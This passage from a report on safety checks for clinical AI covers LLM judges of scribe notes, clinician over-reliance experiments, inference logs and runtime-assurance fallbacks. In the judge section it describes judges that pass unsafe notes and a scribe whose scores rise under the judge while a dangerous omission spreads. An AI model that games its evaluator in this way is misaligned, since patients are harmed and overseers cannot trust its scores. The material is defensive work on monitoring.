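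The cut-offs also did not transfer to real scribe notes, where the pipeline marked an average of 2.0 facts per note as absent, compared with 1.1 in the constructed notes. The census found an important omission in 15.4% of notes, or 154 in 1,000. The table applies the rates measured on real notes to that number.

| Check | Of 154 notes with an omission, flagged | Of 846 other notes, flagged |
|---|---|---|
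| Ordinary judge | 46 | 83 |
| Single prompt, original cut-off | 131 | 374 |
| Single prompt, cut-off reset on real notes | 50 | 44 |
| Pipeline, original rule | 80 | 190 |

With the cut-off reset, about half of the single prompt's flags are correct, but it misses two-thirds of the omissions. Some of the flags in the last column may be justified, because the census panel used a strict standard that excluded many smaller failures.

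In the census, changing only the reviewing model's instruction from strict to lenient raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. If a vendor says that a judge approved 95% of its notes, a hospital learns little unless it also knows the judge's instructions.

### When a judge changes care

An automated judge that scores last month's notes for a report does not directly affect patients, but it becomes part of the treatment process if it blocks drafts, rewrites them or decides which ones a clinician reviews. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, argue that using a judge in this way needs its own evidence. The paper is a perspective article published in November 2026, and nobody has yet tested its recommendations as a package.

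The main example is an AI scribe that leaves out an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge's criteria do not cover follow-up instructions, the note passes. If the team then keeps the highest-scoring version of the scribe, the omission may become more common while the scores improve.

A judge can agree with doctors on most notes and still miss the unsafe ones. If 5 of 100 notes are unsafe and the judge passes all 100, it agrees with the doctors on 95% of the notes but misses all five unsafe ones. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of a paediatric tool in which judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale but, when limited to pass or fail, passed 89–100% of the answers physicians considered unsafe.

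Wrongly blocking an output can also do harm. The paper cites a prompt designed to make models more cautious. The prompt cut unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points, as scored by a judge, but also cut correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. If a judge suppresses a correct warning about a drug interaction, the doctor never sees the warning and so has no reason to complain.

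For this reason, Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians review samples of the answers a live judge rejects as well as those it accepts. A hospital would need to keep the blocked answers and sample them separately, because a random sample of all answers would include too few of them. If a judge blocks 20 of 1,000 answers a day and the hospital reviews a random 20 of the 1,000, it will see a blocked answer about once every two and a half days.

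The reviewers should not know the judge's verdict, since it might influence theirs. To detect changes in the judge, the hospital should also rerun a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled, because a vendor can update the underlying model without changing the product's name. Checking whether the judge still works on current patients requires fresh cases.

Switching off a faulty judge is also risky if staff rely on it to stop unsafe answers. The paper advises checking the fallback before the judge goes live.

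### Decision2Care

All these checks try to recover something from free text. Bao and colleagues' own system, Decision2Care, avoids the problem by producing no text when it makes a decision. The November 2026 study describes how it works up an emergency patient:

1. The model receives the information gathered so far and a list of possible actions, such as examining the patient, ordering blood tests, requesting a scan or making the final diagnosis.
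2. It returns a probability for every option.
3. A separate program with fixed rules takes the most probable action. For yes-or-no questions, such as whether to order a particular test, it acts if the probability is at least 50%.
4. The program adds the result to the patient's information, and the cycle repeats.

At each step the system logs the question, the information available, all the probabilities and the rule. For one patient who had recently had her gallbladder removed, the system used the history alone to estimate an 89% probability of an inflamed gallbladder and a 5% probability of a blood clot in the lung. The probability of a clot rose to 45% after an abdominal scan and 96% after a chest scan. A doctor reviewing the case can see that the first estimate was absurd and which result corrected it.

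The system can order only tests on the fixed list, which rules out nonexistent tests but also useful ones that somebody forgot to list.

On the 546 stored admissions, which covered 12 diseases, Decision2Care was right 86.5% of the time. MIRA-v2 scored between 86.1% and 91.7%, so the restricted design may be somewhat less accurate than the best language models. Decision2Care took a median of 2.2 seconds per work-up, compared with 92 to 100 seconds for MIRA-v2.

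That speed lets researchers test the system's reasons better than they could by reading an explanation. They can remove a result, run the case again and see whether the diagnosis changes. In the 37 pancreatitis patients who had lipase and amylase tests, the two blood tests for the condition, removing those results lowered accuracy by 54 percentage points. Removing any other source of information made no difference.

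Decision2Care also gives a confidence in its final diagnosis after one work-up. At a threshold of 70%, it kept 269 diagnoses, of which 265 were right, and sent 277 for review, of which 67 were wrong. A clinician would therefore have checked about four cases for each error found.

The four confident errors all involved the gallbladder, bile ducts or pancreas, and according to the log, each stemmed from a single imaging report. In one, the report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis", and the system diagnosed acute cholecystitis in a patient who had pancreatitis.

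Bao and colleagues ran an experiment resembling the hypothetical sepsis case, in which software replaced a high lactate with an average value. They replaced the decisive results with normal findings, and accuracy fell to 22.2%. Confidence also fell, so the system kept only 4.2% of cases instead of about half, though about one in six of the cases it kept was still wrong. In the sepsis case, a drop in confidence would have given the nurse a reason to look again, without showing what was wrong.

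All of this evidence is retrospective. The tests had already happened, and the system could retrieve only results in the record. The researchers evaluated confidence as a way to rank cases, so a hospital would have to check locally how well calibrated that confidence is. Nobody has yet tested prospectively whether clinicians use the log, how long they spend on it or whether patients benefit.

### Seconds, false blocks and reading time

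| Check | Added time | Correct output held back or sent for review | What the clinician reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting quotes | Not measured | None, unless software blocks claims with incomplete quotes | About three claims and their quotes per answer |
| Five MIRA-v2 work-ups | At least 90 seconds in parallel; about 8 minutes in sequence | Most of the roughly 40% of cases sent for review | The case |
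| Decision2Care's confidence | A fraction of a second | 210 of 277 cases sent for review | The case and the log |
| Single prompt for omissions, after reset | Not measured | 5.2% of real notes without a verified error | The whole note against the transcript |
| Pipeline for omissions | Not measured | 22.4% of real notes without a verified error | One named fact, with its source |

How much delay matters depends on the task. Penda's AI Consult had to respond in under three seconds because the patient was in the room. A doctor who signs notes at the end of a clinic would not notice a two-minute check running in the background.

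Automatic blocking seems hard to justify for most of these checks. If software hid every claim whose quote was incomplete, it would remove about 63% of the claims in Claude Opus 5's answers, and the guidelines support most of those hidden claims. Showing the quote and letting the doctor decide takes a few seconds of reading.

Few studies have measured reading time. In a separate part of Bao and colleagues' study, intensive care clinicians took a median of 1.2 minutes to review a prediction of death. They had just spent 3.4 minutes making their own prediction, so a doctor new to the case would probably take longer.

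The content of a flag may matter as much as the number of flags. Suppose a doctor needs two minutes to compare a note with its transcript and 20 seconds to check one named fact. For 1,000 notes, checking the single prompt's 94 flags after the reset, at two minutes each, would take just over three hours and find 50 omissions. Checking the pipeline's 270 flags, at 20 seconds each, would take an hour and a half and find 80. The pipeline costs $0.45 a note to run, against $0.046 for the single prompt, so at those reading times it would save more than an hour and a half of a doctor's time for roughly $400 extra.

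## Experiments on whether seeing more improves clinicians' decisions

A check that finds an error helps the patient only if the clinician then makes a better decision. To test whether clinicians do, researchers give them cases with known answers, vary what the screen shows about an AI tool's output, and compare the decisions. A good display should produce appropriate reliance, which means that clinicians follow the tool when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

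### Following and overruling

| | Clinician follows the AI | Clinician overrules the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | Appropriate | Under-reliance |
| AI wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate |

Overall accuracy combines cases where the tool is right with cases where it is wrong, so it can rise while clinicians get worse at catching the tool's errors. Suppose a tool answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. Clinicians follow it 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, so they answer correctly in 720 of the 900 cases and in 20 of the other 100. Their overall accuracy is 74%. A new display then makes the tool look more convincing, and clinicians follow it 95% of the time. Their accuracy rises to 86%, but the number of the tool's errors they catch falls from 20 to 5.

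*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports both gains and harms. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw the answer and sources from CORA, a language-model tool the researchers had built, and could change their own answers.

| | Right after seeing CORA | Wrong after seeing CORA |
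|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong alone | 110 | 105 |

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with CORA. The average hides 23 decisions in which a physician gave up a correct answer. To separate the two effects, the study used a pair of rates:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of decisions that physicians corrected when they had been wrong and CORA was right. It was 110 of 171, or 64.3% (95% confidence interval 56.9–71.4%).
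- Relative self-reliance is the share of correct answers that physicians kept when CORA was wrong. It was 31 of 48, or 64.6% (51.0–78.4%).

Perfect reliance would score 100% on both, and blind obedience would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

The paper emphasises false reliance, but these physicians missed more correct answers through under-reliance. They failed to take up correct advice 61 times and abandoned a correct answer 17 times when CORA was wrong. By the published counts, they also abandoned six correct answers that CORA had agreed with. The counts also imply that CORA alone was right about 87.5% of the time, so these physicians would have scored higher by accepting all its advice. A hospital might still worry more about the 17 errors that followed wrong advice, because its own software would have introduced them.

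The results for X-rays are similarly mixed. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, AI corrected inexperienced residents' diagnoses in 4.1% of patients and led them to reject a correct diagnosis in 1.5%. For every 1,000 children, that is 41 corrected diagnoses and 15 new errors, but a report of only the net gain would show 26 more correct diagnoses.

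### The 2023 experiment with biased AI

The usual reference point for this research is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, JAMA, 2023), an experiment that tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model with a systematic bias. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

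Each participant saw up to nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were causes. Two cases came without AI predictions, to measure baseline accuracy. Six came with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to see image-based explanations with the predictions.

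Baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that level in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Explanations recovered 2.3 points of the loss from the biased model, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have done nothing or helped a fair amount, but given this result they are very unlikely to cancel an 11-point loss.

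Without explanations, one biased prediction undid the benefit of about four standard ones. If these results carried over to practice, such a tool would need to give unbiased predictions in at least four-fifths of cases to do more good than harm.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a smaller imaging experiment with a similar result. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, then with both the prediction and a saliency map. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the map added, but the last increase was not statistically significant.

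*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, distinguishes plausible explanations, which match what a clinician expects, from faithful ones, which reflect the calculation the model performed. This distinction may help explain these results. Clinicians can judge only plausibility by looking at an explanation. A heatmap that highlights the right part of the lung makes a prediction look sound even when the model relied on something else.

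### Wrong advice from language models

Training clinicians about AI does not seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

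Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the difference in those cases was about twice as large. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial cannot show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

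Clinicians' own mistakes will sometimes match the AI's by coincidence. Few studies allow for this, but Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) found a good way to do so in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, with and without an assistant that listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The assistant still ran in the background when the doctors worked without it.

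When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not. Most of this agreement would therefore have happened without the suggestion, and at most about 17 percentage points look like over-reliance. Even that difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 2.08, 0.89 to 5.19).

With the assistant, the share of consultations in which one of the doctor's three diagnoses was correct rose by 12.3 percentage points overall (2.7 to 22.6), and consultations took 10.7% longer. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because the unassisted doctors could not look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

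Specialised imaging tools have also produced adverse and null results. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a test with 60 mammograms, including 14 on which the AI gave a false negative. On those 14, radiologists working without AI had 32% higher sensitivity than those using it. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* summarises a prospective study of four commercial tools. Some radiologists read 6 to 17 seconds faster per case, but accuracy did not improve and false positives increased.

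### Citations and step-by-step reasoning

Physicians in the CORA study had to rate whether each cited passage supported the tool's answer before deciding whether to change their own answer. How much they relied on the tool depended heavily on those ratings.

| | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: took the correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
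| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the correct answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians were excellent at resisting wrong answers when the sources looked weak, but poor at it when the sources looked strong. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof even when it lacks the fact needed to answer the question.

It was reasonable for physicians to switch to CORA's answer when the sources looked supportive. In the 144 such cases where only the physician or CORA was right, CORA was right in 121 (84%), so a physician who could not tell the cases apart would do well to switch every time. But in the other 23, the sources looked supportive even though CORA was wrong, and spending longer on the same passages might not have helped.

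The finding is weaker because it rests on only 48 decisions in which CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, and because the researchers did not vary the citations experimentally. A physician already partly persuaded by an answer may have rated its sources more generously, which would make the rating partly a result of being persuaded rather than a cause.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a randomised comparison of explanation formats, which gives a better test of cause. In the study, 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' experience diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked alone, and the others saw output from GPT-4, a model several generations old, in one of three formats.

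| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI, in points | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the first on the list | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

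Step-by-step reasoning clearly gave the best results, but it appears from the table to have done little to help radiologists spot errors, since they followed wrong advice about as often as with a bare diagnosis. Part of its advantage came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned in steps. When the researchers kept only cases where GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. They note that this restriction also removed the cases where AI support made the most difference.

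The list of five did worst, which is surprising because doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses. Perhaps including sensible alternatives makes the first entry look well considered. But the percentages for wrong advice come from different cases in each format, and some of those cases may have been harder.

### Confidence scores and traffic lights

An explanation gives reasons for an output, whereas a confidence score or warning indicates how much to doubt it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging trial of such a signal. Seventy-two physicians with AI training evaluated six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors.

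Physicians in the treatment group saw each recommendation with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light-style signal, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. They also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests. The control group saw only the recommendations.

The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (1.4 to 13.9). Planted errors lowered scores by 14 points in the earlier trial in Pakistan, so a signal like this might recover about half of such a loss, though the two trials used different models.

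The interval includes a very small benefit, and the design cannot separate the effects of the traffic light and the benchmark figure. The score also combines sound and flawed recommendations, so it does not measure appropriate reliance. I have a larger reservation that would apply to any trial of this kind. Three other models may easily detect an error that a researcher has written into a recommendation, but they could share a mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself.

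The evidence that scores from the model itself improve decisions is weaker. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports an experiment in breast cancer care with an AI that was about 80% accurate. When the AI showed low confidence, participants reacted sensibly, agreeing with it less (coefficient −0.186, p = 0.005) and taking slightly longer (0.131, p = 0.009), but their diagnostic performance did not change significantly. When it showed high confidence, their performance fell slightly (−0.015, p = 0.020).

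Some studies measure trust instead of decisions. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians made 270 evaluations of outlines that software had drawn on MRI scans. When the display showed where the software was uncertain, they rated their trust 0.60 points higher on a five-point scale (0.42 to 0.78) and finished 6.6 seconds sooner (1.1 to 12.1). Greater trust and faster review would be good if the outlines were right, but a useful display should lower trust in a bad outline and probably slow its review. An average over all the outlines cannot show whether this display did so.

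A clinician's experience may matter as much as what the tool displays. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in which 10 readers evaluated 100 chest imaging cases with help from a language model. High model confidence was associated with correct decisions, and the researchers suggest that expertise protects readers from persuasive but wrong reasoning. Expertise gave only partial protection in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

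### AICare

AICare goes much further than a single score or colour. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, describe it as a tool that Chinese hospitals use to estimate the risk of death within a year for dialysis patients and the risk of preterm birth in multiple pregnancies. The screen has four parts:

- a graph of the patient's predicted risk at every visit
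- a searchable list of the inputs, ranked by their influence on the latest prediction, each of which the clinician can plot on the graph
- a short summary and advice from a language model
- a view that compares the patient's values with those of other patients

Sixteen clinicians, including nurses and medical students, each assessed ten real past cases, five with AICare and five with a static summary of the same record. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if AICare had no effect.

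| Measure | Group | Static summary | AICare | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (0–100) | All 16 | 47.5 | 41.6 | 0.023 |
| Workload | 7 juniors | 51.5 | 45.7 | 0.028 |
| Workload | 9 seniors | 44.4 | 38.4 | 0.306 |
| Seconds per case | 3 juniors | 111 | 75 | 0.130 |
| Seconds per case | 9 seniors | 114 | 132 | 0.263 |
| Correct assessments | 8 in nephrology | 62.5% | 72.5% | 0.619 |
| Confidence (1–5) | All 16 | 3.29 | 3.71 | 0.018 |

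The drop in workload was statistically significant only for juniors, but it averaged about six points in both groups. The study therefore gives little reason to think juniors benefited more.

Seniors took 18 seconds longer per case with AICare, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Screen recordings give better evidence of how they used the time. Seniors inspected points on the risk graph more than three times as often as juniors, and moved more often between past trends and current values. Zhu and colleagues call this adversarial verification, meaning that seniors treated the prediction as a claim to test. Only three juniors had usable recordings, so the comparison needs to be repeated.

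The interviews give examples of what such checking can find. One chief physician noticed that the language model had listed digestive disease as a factor, though the patient's record showed none. An obstetrician questioned how the system filled in missing values, a doubt nobody had a chance to raise about the score of 38 in the sepsis example.

The accuracy result is 29 correct assessments out of 40 instead of 25, a difference too small to be conclusive. Confidence rose more reliably than accuracy, which is a reason for caution. Among the three juniors in the accuracy comparison, correct answers fell from 11 of 15 to 9, a drop that could also easily be due to chance. Some cases had wrong predictions, but the study reports accuracy only for all cases together, so it does not show how often clinicians rejected a wrong prediction. It also had no group that saw AICare's prediction without the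 interactive display, so the benefits might have come from the prediction rather than the display.

### Holding back the output until the clinician commits

A different approach is to hide the AI's output until the clinician has recorded their own answer. The clinician can then compare the two, and the hospital has a record of what the AI changed.

*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but clinicians working with the AI did not automatically outperform the AI alone. This is mild evidence that holding back the AI's output until clinicians have given their own opinion does little harm, but it doesn't show that doing so prevents over-reliance.

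Other studies use the same sequence without testing it. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* had 50 US physicians propose a plan for a patient with chest pain before they saw AI advice. It randomised the patient's apparent race and sex but not the order of the steps. The CORA physicians also gave their own answer first, and they still abandoned a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a wrong one seemed to have support.

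Showing clinicians the AI's output after they have made their own assessment may mainly make them more confident. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents who reassessed mammograms with AI changed their classification in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, usually becoming more confident. Some of these changes may come from reading the mammograms twice, since no group did a second reading without AI.

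Holding back the output would also suit only some tools, such as chatbots and diagnostic aids. A sepsis alert is meant to prompt clinicians who have not thought of sepsis, and image triage has to reorder the worklist before anyone reads the scan.

### How the displays compare

A display can improve reliance only if it looks different when the tool is wrong.

| Display | What could reveal an error | Result so far |
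|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | It highlights the wrong area | No significant protection |
| Step-by-step reasoning | A step that the clinician knows is false | Better decisions, partly because the advice was better |
| Citations | A source that does not support the answer | Strong resistance when clinicians see the gap, weak when they do not |
| The model's confidence | A low figure | More caution, without better diagnoses |
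| Ratings from other models | The other models disagree | Better scores in one trial |
| Output held back | The clinician's own answer differs | No clear advantage over showing it first |

Ratings from other models have the best evidence, though it comes from a single trial with a wide interval. There is also reason to expect them to do better than a model's own confidence score, reasoning and citations, because whatever caused the model's error can affect those too, while a separate model might not make the same error.

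A "lactate pending" notice would not depend on the suspect model either. The experiments described here did not test one, although it would be among the cheapest displays to build.

### Planted errors and real pressure

Nearly all of this evidence comes from written or simulated cases, where participants work without interruption, know they are in a study, and can't harm a patient if they are wrong. Conditions can also be worse than in a clinic. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants viewed X-rays on their own devices, one image at a time, and accuracy was lower than the researchers had expected.

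The errors are also unusually frequent. Half of the recommendations in the traffic-light trial were wrong. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment with 35 clinicians making urgent trauma care decisions, set its simulated AI to be right 75% of the time. The researchers wanted enough errors to measure over-reliance but not so many that participants would stop trusting the system. Clinicians who see errors in half their cases may become suspicious and check more than they would at work. If so, the experiments understate over-reliance on a tool that is usually right.

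Planting errors is useful because studies in working clinics can rarely establish which outputs were wrong. The traffic-light trial gave physicians 216 encounters with a wrong recommendation across both groups. A clinic whose tool was wrong 5% of the time would need 4,320 consultations to produce as many, and experts would then have to establish the right answer in each. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* used an invented AI. One of its authors made up probability scores for 21 eardrum images, and the scores for 3 of them pointed to the wrong diagnosis, so the researchers fully controlled when and how the "tool" failed.

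The reply is strong for comparisons between displays, because if both groups work in the same artificially calm conditions, a difference between them probably comes from the display. It is much weaker for absolute figures. The CORA physicians resisted 65% of wrong answers, but that doesn't show that clinicians on a ward would do the same.

Time pressure could even change the ranking. GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the single diagnosis. At 240 words a minute, the reasoning takes 47 seconds to read and the single diagnosis takes 16, whereas a coloured light takes about a second. Radiologists in an experiment had reason to read the whole explanation, but clinicians in the sinusitis study typically closed a pop-up after 7 seconds.

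## Designs for inference logs and runtime assurance

An inference log records one run of a model, from the data the model received to what the clinician did with the output. A screen can show "lactate pending" only if software has registered that the result is missing. If the software also stores that fact in the log, the hospital can find it after the patient has gone home.

### A record of the 14:00 run

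A usable log of the invented sepsis score might look like this. The extra times and version numbers are invented too.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Patient and encounter | Patient 4471, emergency visit from 13:10 |
| Time of run | 14:00:03, run number 88120 |
| Inputs and their age | Temperature 38.7 °C, 42 minutes old; other vital signs, same age |
| Missing inputs | Lactate: ordered 13:25, no result yet |
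| Values the software filled in | Lactate 1.8 mmol/L, average from the training data |
| Versions | Model 2.3; data preparation 1.8; threshold setting 5 (alert at 45); no prompt |
| Raw output | 38 |
| Checks | Lactate within the possible range: passed |
| Displayed | "38" at 14:05, no warning, no alert |
| User action | Nurse opened the chart at 14:05 and closed it at 14:06 |
| Outcome | Blank until staff can apply a definition of sepsis |

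The entry for filled-in values shows that the lactate value was replaced. A log with only the time and the score would look the same for a patient whose lactate really was 1.8.

The range check passed because it ran after the software had filled in the missing lactate with 1.8, a normal value. To catch the problem, a check has to run on the inputs before the software fills in missing values.

The 15:00 record would show the same substitution, because the laboratory did not post the result until 15:20. A reviewer could then rerun the 14:00 inputs with the true value of 4.2 and get 58, well above the threshold. The reviewer could conclude that the missing result prevented an alert, even though the software worked as designed.

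No single system holds all of this information. The model's server has the inputs and the raw output, but only the health record software can record what appeared on the screen. Penda had no record of what was displayed in its first weeks, so nobody could establish whether an officer had seen the red results for the infant who died. If both systems stored the same run number, a hospital could match their records.

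An inference log needs separate version numbers for the threshold and the model, because a hospital can change one without the other. If the model is a language model, the log also needs a prompt version. *Private Ensembles, Public Confidence* (Vlasiu and Frincu, 2026) describes an autism-screening prototype that stores the prompt version, the model version, the time and the number of repeated answers for every run. These records identify the software that produced an output, but a reviewer would also need the patient's data and the clinician's response.

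The outcome arrives days later, so staff should add it without overwriting anything, and name the definition of sepsis they used.

### Access logs

Hospitals already log who opened each patient's record and when, but such an access log has nothing about how the software arrived at 38.

AI tools can make even the access log less useful. Balonis (2026), in *Clinical AI's Liability Question Is Really an Access Question*, describes hospitals where a tool reads patient records through a shared service account that nobody can trace to a person. One log contains the account name, another contains the request, and the vendor keeps its own usage data.

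Balonis is the chief information security officer of Kiteworks, a data security company, and cites the company's survey of 459 security, compliance and technology professionals. Half said they could not produce a complete record of AI access to data within one business day, and 17% said they could do so within an hour. The answers are self-reported, and Kiteworks has a commercial interest in the problem.

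### What the interoperability standards cover

Hospitals and vendors are more likely to keep comparable logs if they can use formats their software already supports. The main candidates come from FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data, and DICOM, the standard for medical images. An organization called Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE) writes detailed instructions, called profiles, for applying such standards.

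| Format | What it can hold for an AI output | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| FHIR AuditEvent | Who or what acted, when, on which data, and whether the action succeeded | Agreed fields for filled-in values, thresholds and displays |
| FHIR Provenance | Which software produced an entry, when, and from which other entries | Inputs that have no entry of their own; what appeared on the screen |
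| DICOM structured report | Findings, measurements, and the algorithm's name and version | What the radiologist saw and did |
| IHE AI Results profile | Rules for packaging imaging results and showing them in a viewer | Risk scores and language-model answers |

AuditEvent is mainly a format for access logs. It has room for extra details, so a programmer could put the average lactate there, but another hospital's software would be unable to interpret it.

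Provenance comes closer, but it has a gap in this case. Suppose the hospital stores the score of 38 with a list of the chart entries used to calculate it. The list would include the temperature and the pulse, but not the lactate value of 1.8, which came from the software's settings and has no chart entry. A reviewer would have to notice that lactate was missing.

FHIR has many of the parts needed for an inference log. It includes a code for a value that is temporarily unknown but expected, which fits a pending lactate. A reference can also point to a particular version of an entry, so a later correction to the chart need not change the log. But hospitals lack a widely adopted agreement on how to combine these parts into a record of one inference. HL7, the organisation that maintains FHIR, has been drafting guidance on marking data that AI has produced.

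Imaging is further ahead. DICOM's report formats for computer-aided detection on mammograms and chest images can record whether an analysis succeeded, failed or never ran. Viewing software can therefore distinguish "nothing found" from "not analysed", whereas nurses in San Diego could not tell why an alert was absent. The formats can also mark a finding that the software should display, but this does not prove that anyone saw it. IHE has drafted a profile, AI Result Assessment, for recording a radiologist's judgement of a result.

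### Runtime assurance and its origin in aviation

A log helps later patients, but to help the man in the emergency department, software would have to act on the missing lactate at 14:00. Runtime assurance is a design in which a monitor checks each output against preset limits and switches to a safe fallback when the output falls outside them.

Runtime assurance comes from control engineering. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex controller that performs well but is hard to verify with a simple one that engineers can verify thoroughly. The complex controller runs the system until a monitor finds that the system is close to a state from which the simple controller could no longer recover it. The simple controller then takes over. In 2017 the standards body ASTM published a practice for using this approach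 in aircraft.

The F-16 fighter has had a related system since 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain, and if a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The principle is the same, although this system monitors a person instead of a complex controller.

This works because a computer can measure the distance to the ground and because pulling up is nearly always safer than crashing. Some medical devices meet similar conditions. Certain automated insulin pumps return to a preset rate when the glucose sensor stops sending readings. Researchers have tested such pumps in patients, but they tested the whole system rather than this fallback on its own.

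A sepsis score meets neither condition. No sensor measures sepsis directly, so a monitor has nothing like an altitude to compare with the score. No single action is safe for every patient either, since giving antibiotics to everyone or to no one would cause harm. A clinical version therefore has to rely more on checking the inputs, and its fallback is usually a warning or a simpler tool for a person to use.

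### A clinical version, step by step

For the invented patient, it could work like this:

1. Before filling any gaps, the software compares the model's inputs with the orders in the chart. It finds a lactate order from 13:25 and no result.
2. It fills the gap with 1.8 and runs the model, which returns 38. It then runs the model again with a high lactate, say 4.0.
3. It checks both scores against output limits, such as the range from 0 to 100.
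4. It compares both scores with the alert threshold of 45. If they fall on opposite sides, the missing result could decide whether an alert appears, so the software switches to its fallback.
5. It displays a notice, such as "Lactate pending since 13:25, sepsis score incomplete", and logs every step.

The second run provides most of the useful information. If the score rises evenly from 38 at a lactate of 1.8 to 58 at 4.2, it would be about 56 at a lactate of 4.0 and would cross the threshold at about 2.6. The output limits in step 3 would catch a score of 380 but not a misleading score of 38.

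Running the model twice also reduces the number of notices. Suppose a department orders 40 lactates a day and each is pending for one or two hourly runs. A notice for every gap would mean 40 to 80 a day. If the missing result could change the alert in only one case out of eight, the department would get 5 to 10. These numbers are illustrative, and a hospital could measure its own by running the check silently for a month.

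One possible fallback is a simpler score, such as the National Early Warning Score (NEWS2), which UK hospitals use and which needs only bedside observations. New confusion scores 3 points, which is enough by itself to call for an urgent review, and a temperature of 38.7 °C adds another point. This man would therefore have qualified for an urgent review under NEWS2 without a lactate result. But his case favours NEWS2 because the score gives a lot of weight to confusion. A patient with a high lactate and nearly normal observations could score low on both tools.

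Another fallback is to show no score. COMPOSER does something like this when it labels a patient "indeterminate". A visible label is important because a nurse could easily take a blank space to mean that the patient is at low risk.

The designers also have to decide what happens if the monitor fails. If the score disappears, a minor fault in the monitor could switch off the sepsis alert for the whole hospital. If the score stays on the screen, staff may not notice that the checks have stopped. Keeping the score and marking it "unchecked" seems better for a sepsis alert, while stopping might be better for a tool that recommends drug doses.

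### Machine-readable specifications

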